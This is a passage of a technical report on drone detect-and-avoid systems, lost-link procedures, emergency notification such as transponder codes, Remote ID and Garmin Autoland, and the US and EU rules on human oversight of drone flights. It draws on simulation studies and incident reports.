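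Bright lights may not be enough to help pilots see drones. In *Pilot Visual Detection of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Wallace, Loffi and colleagues, 2018), pilots saw drones with strobe lights on only 7.7% of daylight passes. That was three sightings, too few to tell whether the lights helped.

A hovering drone is hard to see partly because people notice movement. Matt Vance, one of the researchers, said in General Aviation News' *Pilots approaching a runway can't spot a drone* (2019) that a stationary drone "becomes part of the background". An aircraft on a collision course is hard to see for the same reason, even when it is moving. Suppose two aircraft will collide in ten seconds. Five seconds later, each has covered half its distance to the collision point. The triangle formed by the two aircraft and that point is half the size but the same shape, so each pilot still sees the other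 aircraft in the same direction, at the same spot on the windscreen, but larger.

To a pilot on a collision course, a small drone appears to grow noticeably only shortly before impact. The 29 cm wide quadcopter in the 2019 experiment would appear about 1.5 arcminutes across at 643 m, close to the limit of normal eyesight. One second before impact, it would still look smaller than the full moon. The drone that moved from side to side was easier to see than one on a steady collision course would be, so its 50% detection rate probably overstates how often pilots would spot the latter.

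People on the ground also struggle to see drones and judge their height relative to other aircraft. In some photographs taken from the ground, the Cessna looked much closer to the drone's height than it was. In a test by the FAA (2019), tower controllers saw a small drone on only 19 of the 72 occasions when one was near the airfield, and they generally overestimated its height.

A remote pilot using the drone's camera may not have enough time either. In the 2019 experiment, the Cessna was almost invisible in the drone's video 30 seconds before it passed, and its landing lights were fairly obvious at 10 seconds. Even if the remote pilot reacted instantly, a drone descending at 3 m/s would drop only 30 m in those 10 seconds, while an aircraft at 100 knots would cover 514 m.

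### Well clear and the risk ratio

Detect-and-avoid systems are supposed to keep a drone well clear of other aircraft by acting earlier and more reliably than people. The US standard for large drones defines "well clear" partly by the time left before a potential collision, whereas definitions for small drones often use distance alone. *Wireless communication for safe UAVs* (2019) gives a minimum separation of 600 to 1,500 m horizontally or 75 to 90 m vertically, and a smaller collision-avoidance volume of 150 m by 30 m. A drone that comes within 600 m horizontally and 75 m vertically of another has about a 10% chance of entering the smaller volume, and most that enter it do not collide.

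Researchers call an approach within about 150 m horizontally and 30 m vertically a *near mid-air collision*. They measure how well an avoidance system works by its *risk ratio*:

Risk ratio = near collisions with the system ÷ near collisions without it

A risk ratio of 0.1 means the system prevents 90% of near mid-air collisions overall. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, sets targets of 0.18 when only one aircraft has a collision avoidance system and 0.04 when both do. The ASTM standard for small drones also uses 0.18, for encounters with aircraft that broadcast their position.

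### Stop, turn or change height?

Slowing down seems natural for an aircraft that can hover, and it keeps the aircraft on its planned route. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, compared it with other ways of avoiding a collision. In one set of simulations, a hovering helicopter-like aircraft had to avoid a fixed-wing aircraft:

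| How the hovering aircraft avoids the other | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Changes speed | 0.209 |
| Turns | 0.172 |
| Climbs or descends | 0.028 |

Continuing to hover would score 1 by definition. Changing height worked much better than the alternatives, partly because a hovering aircraft has to pick up speed before it can turn. In the simulation, it had to reach 30 knots at a gentle acceleration of 0.0625 g, which takes about 25 seconds. The figures might differ for a small drone that accelerates hard but descends slowly.

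In cruising flight, changing speed was also 6 to 69 times riskier than turning or changing height. It cannot prevent a head-on collision. If a drone flying at 15 m/s meets an aircraft at 51 m/s head-on from 1 km away, they collide in 15 seconds. If the drone brakes to a hover, they collide in just under 19 seconds, which gives other people more time to react but leaves the drone in the aircraft's path.

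Adding speed changes to a system that already recommends turns and height changes brought a small benefit if the aircraft followed every instruction. It could increase the risk of a near collision if a human pilot might follow only some of them. In one calculation, that risk rose by 44% because the pilot sometimes followed only the speed instruction. Speed instructions therefore make more sense for an aircraft that responds automatically.

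An automatic manoeuvre can also cause a collision. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 simulated encounters between Amazon's MK30 delivery drone and helicopters, small planes, ultralights and hot-air balloons. The drone typically detected the other aircraft at under 1 km, less than 20 seconds before their closest approach. It could move up to 30 m from its route in any sideways or vertical direction while keeping its forward speed. The 30 m limit was meant to keep it away from buildings and other drones' routes.

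Callari and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the direction. The first steered the drone directly away from where the other aircraft was likely to pass. The second steered it away from the geometric plane containing both aircraft's directions of travel. If both were flying level at the same height, that plane would be horizontal, so the drone would climb or descend.

| | No manoeuvre | Away from the predicted position | Away from the plane |
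|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 980 | 81 | 34 |
| Of these, caused by the manoeuvre | 0 | 48 | 9 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Risk ratio without balloons | 1 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Moving out of the geometric plane works better because cameras measure direction well but distance poorly. An error in distance shifts the predicted position mostly within that plane, so the obvious escape within it may take the drone the wrong way. Leaving the plane increases the separation even if the distance estimate is wrong. But when the researchers allowed the drone only 15 m of vertical movement, the ranking reversed, because leaving the plane usually meant climbing or descending.

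When the drone did not manoeuvre, more than half the collisions involved balloons, and both methods avoided all but one of those. The overall risk ratios therefore overstate how well the system avoided powered aircraft, as the last row shows. They also can't be compared directly with ICAO's targets, because Callari and colleagues counted only much closer approaches, for example within 7 m horizontally and 3.5 m vertically for powered aircraft. With the simpler method, most of the remaining collisions would not have happened if the drone had done nothing. A regulator should therefore ask how many collisions the manoeuvres caused, as well as for the risk ratio.

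### From TCAS to ACAS X

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which US authorities made mandatory after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS gets the positions of other aircraft from their transponders and projects both flight paths forward at constant velocity. If the projected paths bring the aircraft too close, TCAS compares a climb with a descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond, and picks whichever gives more vertical separation. It then recommends the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

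If both aircraft have TCAS, their systems coordinate over a data link. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects a direction first and sends the other a "do not climb" or "do not descend" message, so that the aircraft move in opposite directions. According to simulations that Katz and colleagues cite in their 2025 review, TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its instructions. It offers no protection against a small drone without a transponder.

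TCAS uses many hand-written rules, which makes it hard to adapt to drones. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses a table of costs instead. Engineers calculate the table by working backwards from a possible collision:

Cost of an action = its immediate cost + average of the lowest costs one step later

A collision carries a very large penalty, while issuing or reversing an instruction carries a small one. In flight, the software looks up its estimate of the current situation and chooses the action with the lowest average penalty. The average gives more weight to likely outcomes and allows for changes in the other aircraft's speed and direction. If the two aircraft are at almost the same height, the software may wait until it is clearer which will pass above the other.

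ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, Xu is for larger drones, sXu is for small drones, and Xr is for helicopters and air taxis. Many drones climb and descend slowly, so the drone versions can also recommend turns. Coordinating turns is harder than coordinating height changes. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but when one is overtaking the other they should turn in opposite directions. ACAS Xu uses a separate table to choose the message that coordinates the turns.

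ACAS X can also use radar or cameras to detect aircraft without transponders. It handles uncertainty better than TCAS, but a drone's failsafe response is preprogrammed rather than random. A system that had access to the drone's lost-link plan could therefore predict its next move much more accurately than one that only tracked its braking.

### Überlingen: two instructions, one collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet (11,000 m) near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued a command to climb to the Tupolev crew and a command to descend to the 757 crew. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the TCAS commands. The 757 crew followed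 TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing everyone on board.

Either plan might have worked on its own. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, after the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet (335 m), so the Tupolev would probably have passed safely below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed, the two would have moved apart, as TCAS was designed to ensure. Katz and colleagues treat the accident as an example of what can go wrong when people do not behave as the TCAS logic assumes.

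At the time, guidance on whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller was inconsistent. ICAO clarified in 2003 that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller should stop trying to change the aircraft's flight path. Engineers also improved how TCAS reverses its instructions when one aircraft is not following them.

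The accident is a strong argument against letting human commands always override automatic ones. The controller was right that the aircraft were in danger, and descending was a reasonable way to avoid a collision, but TCAS had already assigned the descent to the other aircraft. Similarly, a remote pilot who orders a drone to hold or return during a coordinated manoeuvre may cancel a movement that the other aircraft's manoeuvre depends on.

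The remote pilot can still have a say. The software could give its own manoeuvre priority for the few seconds it lasts and then return control, much as automatic ground collision avoidance does on F-16s. It could also take the pilot's preference into account. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) tested software that combines a remote pilot's delayed command with onboard detect and avoid. On average, 84% of the combined commands matched the pilot's choice of manoeuvre type and direction, and the rest at least matched the pilot's choice of horizontal or vertical movement. About 98% of the encounters in which the drone still failed to stay well clear involved a fast aircraft turning towards it. An onboard system can also fail when the other aircraft changes course.

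### When many drones divert at once

An airspace closure, a network fault or a bad software update can make a whole fleet of drones hold or land at once, much as a power cut stranded robotaxis across San Francisco. If the drones all fly straight back to one base at the same default height, their paths meet above the landing pads. Operators can assign different heights and arrival times in advance, but this works only if the drones have enough power to wait.

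Automatic collision avoidance is less suited to crowded airspace. ACAS X first assesses each nearby aircraft separately, then chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In one of Katz and colleagues' examples, one aircraft is on each side, equally close, so turning left is as bad as turning right and the system recommends no manoeuvre. Such encounters are rare among airliners but could be common above a drone base when many drones return at once.

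*Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) examines how traffic could make way for a single emergency. The researchers simulated more than 900 forced landings by a light aircraft without engine power, using recorded traffic around Washington, D.C. Their software first looks for a landing route that avoids other aircraft, and it found one in 60% of cases. It resolves the remaining conflicts by moving the other traffic, because the gliding aircraft has few alternatives.

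The software found a solution for all 575 conflicts. In 27% of the solutions, aircraft waited on the ground. For aircraft already in the air, the software prioritised a change of speed (36% of all solutions), then a change of height (12%), then a longer route (6%) and, as a last resort, a diversion to a holding point (18%). The process took at most 5.7 seconds, including one second for communication. In 93.5% of cases, the instruction came at least 35 seconds before the conflict, but the shortest notice was 7.7 seconds, which might be too little for a human pilot.

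These results show that software can clear a path quickly if nearby aircraft share their routes and follow instructions, but a drone with a broken link might not do either. The diversions averaged 23.4 nautical miles (43 km), too far for many battery-powered delivery drones. Tekaslan and colleagues did not measure the resulting delays or test how many aircraft a landing site could receive at once, and they left simultaneous emergencies for future work.

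Simple arithmetic shows why landing capacity matters. Each pad can take only as many drones, one after another, as there is time for before their power runs out:

Drones that can land = number of pads × (time available ÷ time per landing), with the bracket rounded down

Suppose a base has 40 drones in the air and four pads, and each landing occupies a pad for 90 seconds. If the drones normally fly for 20 minutes each, two land every minute on average, which is within the pads' capacity of 2.7. But if all the drones return together with eight minutes of power left, each pad can receive only five of them, and the other 20 have to come down somewhere else.

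The waiting drones also need space. Stacking 40 of them 30 m apart would take almost 1.2 km of height, about ten times the 120 m limit that applies to many small-drone flights. Holding them side by side, 150 m apart, would take an area of roughly 900 by 750 m. Drones that share accurate positions could safely hold closer together, but they may be unable to share them if a network fault caused the hold.

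In this example, the operator could double the number of pads, find enough other landing sites nearby, or keep no more than 20 drones in the air. All 40 could also land if they returned with 15 minutes of power left. The right number depends on the worst conditions the operator expects, because a headwind slows the return and leaves less power for waiting.

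## How do controllers and other pilots learn that a drone has a problem?

Other aircraft can make way for a drone in trouble only if their pilots or controllers know about it. When a large drone loses its radio link, its transponder sends a special code, its remote pilot contacts air traffic control, and a controller warns nearby aircraft by radio. Most small drones have no transponder and fly where no controller is watching, so people outside the operator's team may never learn of the problem.

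### What code 7400 tells a controller

A transponder answers radar signals with a four-digit code and usually the aircraft's height. Controllers assign most codes to tell aircraft apart, but a few have fixed meanings, such as 7500 for a hijacking, 7600 for a failed radio and 7700 for other emergencies. In the US, 7400 means that a drone has lost its link. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop*, explain that the code covers a failure of either the uplink, which carries commands, or the downlink, which carries the drone's status. Some drones switch to 7400 automatically, and all US air traffic control systems recognise it.

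The drone sends the four-digit code without any action by the remote pilot. The code shows the controller which aircraft has lost its link, but not when it will turn, where it will go or what it will do if the link stays down. In earlier research for the FAA, controllers said they wanted to know all of this, and also how long a drone waits before it sends the code. Nearby pilots depend on the controller to tell them about the lost link, because cockpit traffic displays generally show another aircraft's position and height but not its code.

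### The phone call and the filed route

On many large drones, the remote pilot's voice travels over the control link to a radio on the aircraft, which relays it to the controller. If the link fails, the controller may lose contact with both the drone and its pilot. The pilot knows the drone's programmed route but then has to ring the control centre to explain it. A supervisor may take the call and pass the details to the controller handling the drone.

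Filing the lost-link route before the flight saves some of that time. Flight plans for drones in the US sometimes include the points where the drone will turn or divert, but the format varies from one control centre to another. Controllers asked for short briefing sheets at their desks, with maps and phone numbers. Researchers also recommended that operators describe routes by distance and direction from radio beacons instead of by latitude and longitude, which are hard to locate quickly on a screen.

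### How much warning does a controller need?

Thompson and colleagues tested how soon controllers need a drone's route and how long they need to prepare for its first turn. Ten controllers from seven US centres each worked 14 half-hour scenarios in simulated airspace above 24,000 feet (7,300 m) in the western US, without the assistant who often helps with data entry. In 13 scenarios, a drone resembling a small jet or a single-engine turboprop lost its link and sent the transponder code 7400. In 12 of those, it later turned on to a new route, which the controller had to enter into the computer while moving other traffic and coordinating with neighbouring controllers.

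The route reached the controller either one or four minutes after the code, and the drone turned either two or four minutes after that. The study also compared three ways of delivering the route: the remote pilot read it out over the radio, a supervisor handed over a written copy, or it appeared on the controller's screen, ready to accept with a click.

| Average result | Read out by the pilot | Written copy | Sent to the screen |
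|---|---|---|---|
| First route entry after delivery | 105 s | 43 s | 58 s |
| Final route entry after delivery | 228 s | 110 s | 63 s |
| Workload due to the lost link (1–10) | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Effectiveness of the method (1–10) | 5.0 | 5.6 | 8.8 |

Reading out a route with seven elements tied up the radio frequency. The controller had to write the route down, read it back and type it in, and could make a mistake at each step. With only two minutes' notice, many controllers were still entering or correcting the route after the drone had turned.

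Thompson and colleagues recommend that controllers receive the route within two minutes of the lost link, and that the drone wait at least four more minutes before turning. The two-minute limit is a judgement, since the researchers tested only one and four minutes. Controllers preferred one minute but could accept four, and they did not rate their workload reliably higher than normal while they waited. But when the pilot read out the route, controllers rated overall safety at 8.5 out of 10 after a four-minute wait and 6.9 after one minute. They may have needed the extra time to prepare to write down a long message.

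The evidence for the four-minute minimum comes mainly from entry times and controllers' comments, because controllers' ratings showed no clear preference between two and four minutes. Nearly all the entries were complete within seven minutes, so Thompson and colleagues suggest that a wait of about that length might be best. Automatic delivery could allow a shorter wait. But one controller never entered a route sent to the screen because they didn't notice the small "T" marking it, so messages to controllers, like alerts to remote pilots, have to attract attention.

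The drone turned at a named point on its route, so the controller could enter the change immediately. If it had turned when a timer ran out, where it turned would have depended on its speed, and the controller might have had to correct the entry several times.

Aircraft came too close to each other only three times in the experiment, and none of those involved the drone that had lost its link. But the simulation never included two lost links at once or a lost-link route that changed altitude, and some controllers said that real traffic would have put them under more pressure.

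The recommended times suit large drones better than small ones. In six minutes, the simulated jet would fly about 33 nautical miles (61 km) at its cruising speed. The small multirotor in the earlier battery example could hover for less than five minutes before it had to start flying back, even in still air.

### Putting the lost-link route on the chart

If every drone using an airport followed the same route after losing its control link, controllers could learn that route in advance. US public agencies need a Certificate of Authorization to fly drones in much of the country's airspace. However, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* that these certificates are not meant to inform controllers about lost links. They have no standard layout, so a controller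 may struggle to find the route when a drone loses its link.

The researchers instead added lost-link routes as notes to the published departure, arrival and approach charts that pilots and controllers already use. Five pairs of controllers from nine facilities then handled simulated traffic around Oakland, California, with one controller in each pair working departures and the other arrivals. None had worked with drones before. They completed 12 scenarios with lost links and three without. In a typical lost-link scenario, a drone lost its link soon after take-off, flew to a named point, joined the normal approach and landed itself. The remote pilot could always talk to the controllers, unlike in some of the high-altitude scenarios.

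Afterwards the controllers ranked the situations from easiest (1) to hardest (7):

| What happened | Average rank |
|---|---|
| No lost link | 1.0 |
| Arriving drone continued as planned | 2.8 |
| Departing drone returned without circling | 3.5 |
| Departing drone circled once, then returned | 3.9 |
| Passing drone diverted to a nearby airport | 5.2 |
| Two drones lost their links | 5.4 |
| Arriving drone landed against the flow of traffic | 6.2 |

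In the hardest case, a change in the wind led the airport to reverse the direction of its take-offs and landings after the drone had lost its link. The drone still flew the approach in its original flight plan. Controllers held back departures to keep the runway clear, and about 20 aircraft took off in each scenario, compared with about 26 in the other arrival scenarios. The controllers could foresee the conflict because they knew the drone's route in advance, but nobody could change that route.

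Having the drone circle once before returning was meant to give controllers more time. They ranked this slightly harder than an immediate return, but aircraft came closer together than the required minimum five times with the circle and eight times without it. Only one of the five cases and three of the eight involved a drone, too few to show that circling was safer.

All ten controllers thought published charts were a workable way to communicate lost-link routes, but they rarely consulted the charts because they could ask the remote pilot. The simulation shows that controllers can manage drones on predictable routes, but it hardly tests whether a chart is enough when controllers cannot reach the pilot by radio. Thompson and colleagues recommend that each airport use the same procedures for every drone operator and avoid landings against the flow of traffic.

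### Circling for want of a silence

An incident in England in February 2025 shows why controllers may still need to hear from the remote pilot. A Tekever AR5, a twin-engined fixed-wing drone, was flying from Lydd Airport in Kent when the backup power supply in its ground control unit sounded an alarm because mains power was no longer reaching it. The team connected a petrol generator, but the backup supply still showed no input and had less than six minutes of battery left, according to the AAIB (2025). They made a PAN call to air traffic control, which signals an urgent problem less serious than a mayday.

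The team took a backup supply from a neighbouring control unit, but unlabelled plugs slowed them down. Eighteen minutes after the problem began, they had restored enough control to fly the drone. They chose not to risk losing that control by trying to restore the rest, so they cancelled the PAN and landed normally. According to the AAIB (2025) summary, the drone reportedly had an active transponder, so controllers could see it throughout.

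The drone could have flown home automatically if it had detected a lost link. But it was still receiving a "heartbeat", a regular signal that indicates a working connection, even though the ground control systems were not operating. It therefore entered a holding pattern and would have stayed there until someone switched off the heartbeat or restored contact.

A transponder that sent 7400 only when the heartbeat stopped would not have sent the code in this case. A controller looking at the filed lost-link route would have expected the drone to come back, but it was going to keep circling. The PAN call avoided both problems because the remote pilot's team knew they were losing control, even though the drone had not detected the problem.

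A circuit breaker had cut the mains supply, probably when someone disconnected a laptop's power supply, and resetting the breaker would have solved the problem. The operator has since improved its backup power, labels, wiring diagrams and procedures. In January 2023, another AR5 had lost its link for several minutes over the English Channel because of a satellite antenna fault. According to the AAIB, it also held until contact returned, but it was inside a temporary danger area, which warns other pilots of a hazard before they take off.

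### Why most small drones are silent

A transponder adds weight and cost and uses power, and a small drone flying low may be below radar coverage anyway. US rules also generally bar small drones from using transponders or ADS-B Out (which broadcasts an aircraft's position to controllers and other aircraft) without FAA permission. Thousands of extra signals could crowd the shared frequencies and fill controllers' screens with drones that pose no danger to the traffic they are handling.

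Most drones in the US instead have to use Remote ID, a kind of electronic number plate. About once a second, a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts its identity, position, height, speed and emergency status, along with the position of its control station. The signal typically uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a police officer or passer-by can receive it on a suitable phone. Add-on modules for older drones do not have to broadcast emergency status.

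An officer who sees a drone hovering over a crowd could learn from the emergency field that it has a problem and walk over to its pilot. The broadcast comes straight from the drone, so it can continue after the control link fails. But ASTM F3411, the technical standard behind many Remote ID systems, has a single emergency status, alongside others such as "airborne" and "on the ground". The status does not indicate what has failed or what the drone will do next. As at Lydd, the drone also has to detect the problem before it can report it.

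Remote ID is of little use to the pilot of a passing aircraft, who normally has no receiver for it. Range would be a problem even with a receiver. If the signal carries 1 km, a light aircraft flying at 100 knots towards a hovering drone would reach it about 19 seconds after receiving the signal. Subtracting the 12.5 seconds in the FAA guidance leaves the pilot less than seven seconds to notice the message and find the drone.

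### "Nonconforming" and "contingent"

Drone operators can also warn each other through *drone traffic management*, a set of digital services for sharing flight plans and warnings. It is known as UTM in the US and U-space in the EU. Under ASTM F3548, a standard for connecting these services, each operator reserves blocks of airspace for set periods. The flight then has one of four states:

| State | Meaning |
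|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan is in the system, but the flight has not started |
| Activated | The flight is under way or about to start |
| Nonconforming | The drone has departed from its plan, but the operator expects it to recover |
| Contingent | The drone cannot get back to its plan |

If a gust pushes a delivery drone 50 m outside its reserved airspace, its operator's service marks the flight as nonconforming, then changes it back to activated once the drone returns. If a motor fails and the drone has to land in the nearest field, the flight becomes contingent, and the service publishes the airspace the drone may now need.

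The operator's service sends the change only to other services that have asked for updates about that airspace, which it finds through a shared directory. Those services then warn their own customers. They can also request the troubled drone's latest position, which services do not normally share while a flight is going as planned.

A lost link does not always change the flight's state. If the drone's programmed return stays inside its reserved airspace, the flight may still conform to its plan, and other operators may not be notified. If the drone leaves that airspace, its operator may no longer be receiving its position. At 15 m/s, a drone can be up to 900 m from its last known position after a minute, so the warning may have to cover a large area.

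ASTM F3548 links drone services with each other, so the pilot of a crop-spraying plane or an air ambulance gets no warning from it unless someone passes the message on. Under the EU's U-space rules, a service that monitors whether drones follow their plans must also alert the relevant air traffic control units when a drone strays too far from its plan. A controller can then warn crewed aircraft if they are on the right radio frequency.

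### An aircraft that announces its own emergency landing

Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft and small business jets, lands the aircraft automatically and broadcasts radio messages that any nearby pilot can hear. A passenger can start it by pressing a button if the pilot falls ill. The Epic E1000 AX has several such buttons around the cabin (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). Autoland can also start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. According to The Air Current, a sustained emergency descent after the cabin loses pressure can also trigger it automatically.

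Autoland picks a suitable airport and plans a route that accounts for terrain and bad weather. It broadcasts its intentions on 121.5 MHz, the international emergency frequency, and on the airport's own frequency. Near the airport it lowers the flaps and landing gear, and after landing it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The FAA first certified it in 2020, and Garmin (2026) says that more than 2,500 aircraft now have it. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* reports that nearly 250 of them received it as a later upgrade.

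Its first use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, was climbing through 23,000 feet (7,000 m) after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland systems then engaged automatically, according to a statement from their company, Buffalo River Aviation, quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025).

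The pilots were conscious and could have taken over, but they decided to leave Autoland on. They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know why the pressure had dropped. The company also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", meaning the pilots could not leave some tasks to it and do the rest themselves. They monitored the aircraft, tried to communicate by radio and were ready to fly it if anything went wrong.

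Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Its synthetic voice broadcast the aircraft's position, the runway and the minutes until landing. The tower controller told another pilot to come to a full stop after landing because a King Air with an emergency and no radio contact was approaching. The controller later cleared the King Air to use any runway and told another pilot to wait because the airport was closed. The King Air landed safely.

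The broadcasts also wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation". Buffalo River blamed the automated messages for news reports that the pilots had been unable to fly. The controller still cleared the way, because that depended mainly on the runway and landing time. But a false report of incapacitation could make controllers stop trying to reach a crew who had useful information. In this case, another pilot heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. A safer message would state only what the system has data on, such as that Autoland is flying the aircraft and where it is set to land.

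One successful landing is little evidence of how often Autoland would fail. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that it was still the only recorded use in a real emergency ten months later. The FAA said at the time that it was investigating, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*.

A large drone could announce its plans in much the same way and reach pilots who are not talking to a controller. Spoken messages would work less well for a fleet. If each message took 15 seconds, 20 drones that lost their links at the same time would need five minutes of uninterrupted airtime to announce their plans once, blocking the emergency frequency for everyone else. Digital messages could be much shorter, but nearby aircraft would need equipment to receive them.

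## What do aviation rules require of the human who oversees autonomous flight?

At Lydd, the drone had not detected its own problem, so air traffic control depended on the remote pilot's team to report it. Aviation lawmakers have long assumed that a person oversees each flight. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty on which international air law is based, bars pilotless aircraft from flying over another country without that country's special permission. Modern drone rules differ on what the person in charge must be able to do, and some allow flights on which nobody can intervene.

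The table compares two sets of US rules, one of them still a proposal, with China's rules and the European Union's rules for medium-risk flights.

| Rules | Who is responsible | Ability to intervene | Drones per person | After a lost link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | A certificated remote pilot | Required | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver | The drone must not pose an undue hazard |
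| US Part 108 (proposed) | The company, through an operations supervisor | Required, but mainly through high-level commands | As many as the person can safely manage | The operator's own procedures |
| EU "specific" category | The operator, with a remote pilot for each flight that is not autonomous | Not required on an approved autonomous flight | One in standard scenarios, otherwise decided case by case | Procedures in the risk assessment |
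| China | The operator and licensed controllers | Several people may share it | No single number | An emergency procedure in the flight application |

### One pilot, one drone, in sight

Part 107 of the US aviation regulations has governed most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) since 2016. Each flight has a remote pilot in command, who is "directly responsible" for it and has final authority over it. This pilot must be able to direct the drone so that it follows the rules. Someone without a certificate may fly only under the supervision of a certificated pilot who can take over immediately.

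The pilot must also ensure that the drone will not pose an undue hazard to people, aircraft or property if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. This includes a lost link, so the pilot has to prepare for one before take-off, for example by setting a suitable return height. In an emergency, the pilot may break any Part 107 rule as far as necessary to deal with it.

The pilot must also keep the drone in sight, give way to all other aircraft, and fly only one drone at a time, which keeps the job manageable. A person who can see the drone can usually also see or hear an approaching helicopter without a radio link.

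The FAA can waive the line-of-sight rule if an operator shows that the flight would still be safe. It had approved more than 1,000 waivers by December 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Most of the approved operators detect other aircraft by receiving their ADS-B broadcasts. This works well for aircraft that broadcast, but many gliders, balloons, crop dusters and low-flying helicopters don't have to. GAO notes that the available technologies generally only detect the other aircraft, and the operator then has to steer the drone away. Some drones have software that does this automatically.

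Waivers can also be awkward for companies because, as DRONELIFE points out, Part 107 places responsibility on an individual. Company-wide waivers therefore had to be in one person's name, and that person could be liable for flights that depended on the company's software, staffing and maintenance. AUVSI, a drone industry association, says in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that relying on waivers and exemptions has allowed innovative uses but limited how far they can scale.

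### A supervisor and a coordinator

On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a set of rules to make drone flights beyond visual line of sight routine. The rules would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) flying at or below 400 feet (120 m) for purposes such as deliveries, crop spraying and surveying.

The FAA's proposal would replace the remote pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, including staff training, while flight coordinators would oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Neither would need a pilot certificate, but both would need a government security check that could include fingerprinting. The company would be responsible for making sure they were competent. A coordinator would need five hours' experience on the type of drone they supervised, according to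 DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* (2025).

Coordinators would have less direct control than today's pilots. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's survey of the public comments, explains that they would give high-level commands through an automated system. For instance, they could tell a drone to hold or land but would not steer it with a joystick. Many operators objected that this would remove a safety backstop and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. Drone U, a drone training school, recommends in *Part 108* keeping manual control for when the automation malfunctions.

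The British accidents described earlier give some support to both sides. For two minutes after the drone's automatic return failed, the police pilot in Oxfordshire could have flown it back by hand. Near Willington, someone cancelled an automatic return and flew the drone into a power line. A coordinator who can order a landing but cannot steer would avoid a mistake like the one near Willington, but could do little if the drone could no longer determine its position.

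The proposal sets no fixed limit on how many drones one person may oversee. Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that a company could not give a coordinator more drones than that person could safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would assess plans to fly several drones case by case. Separate limits apply to fleet size, such as 100 active aircraft for a company with a basic delivery permit.

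It is important that the standard includes emergency conditions, because several drones may need help at once. But what it requires depends on which emergencies the FAA means. One drone with a failing motor needs much less attention than twenty that a thunderstorm has forced to turn back. A counterproposal from a coalition of drone groups, published by DroneXL, would keep the present limit of one aircraft per pilot for simpler flights, unless the FAA granted a waiver. It would also require pilots to be certificated and to have at least ten hours' experience on each type of drone they fly out of sight.

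Moving responsibility from pilots to companies also has critics. The delivery company DroneUp supports most of the proposal but opposes removing the remote pilot. It considers the title "flight coordinator" ambiguous and lacking the rigour of established aviation roles. TTD (2025), a federation of transport unions, objects that drone companies would face lower standards for managers, aircraft and pilots than other commercial aviation.

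Making the company responsible seems right for faults that only the company can fix, such as the software update that shut off the Amazon drones' motors. But a certificate shows that a person has passed an independent test, and the risk of losing it gives them a reason to refuse an unsafe instruction from an employer. The FAA could keep that protection by certifying coordinators without requiring them to learn to fly by hand.

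### Lost links and the records they leave

Under the proposal, operators would need adequate radio coverage in their flight area and a procedure for when communication fails. The FAA would review both when it approved the area. A company could therefore choose whether its aircraft would return, land or divert, depending on the area.

The proposal would also keep many control links off the unlicensed radio bands that Wi-Fi uses. DroneUp calls this one of the rule's strongest safety provisions, because nobody can guarantee that an unlicensed band will be free of interference. The coalition replies that these bands have proved reliable and that a drone that suffers interference flies home. That is often true for a single drone with enough power and a clear path, but interference over a busy delivery base could send many drones home at once.

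Operators would have to report to the FAA every loss of control or communication, unplanned landings, and each drone's total flight hours. These figures would give a rate of lost links per flight hour, which accident bulletins cannot provide. The coalition objects that constant reporting would overload the FAA with data of little value, and wants operators to keep routine records themselves. But a count of incidents means little without the number of hours flown. Reporting yearly totals for each type of drone might meet both concerns.

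### Who gives way to an aircraft nobody can see?

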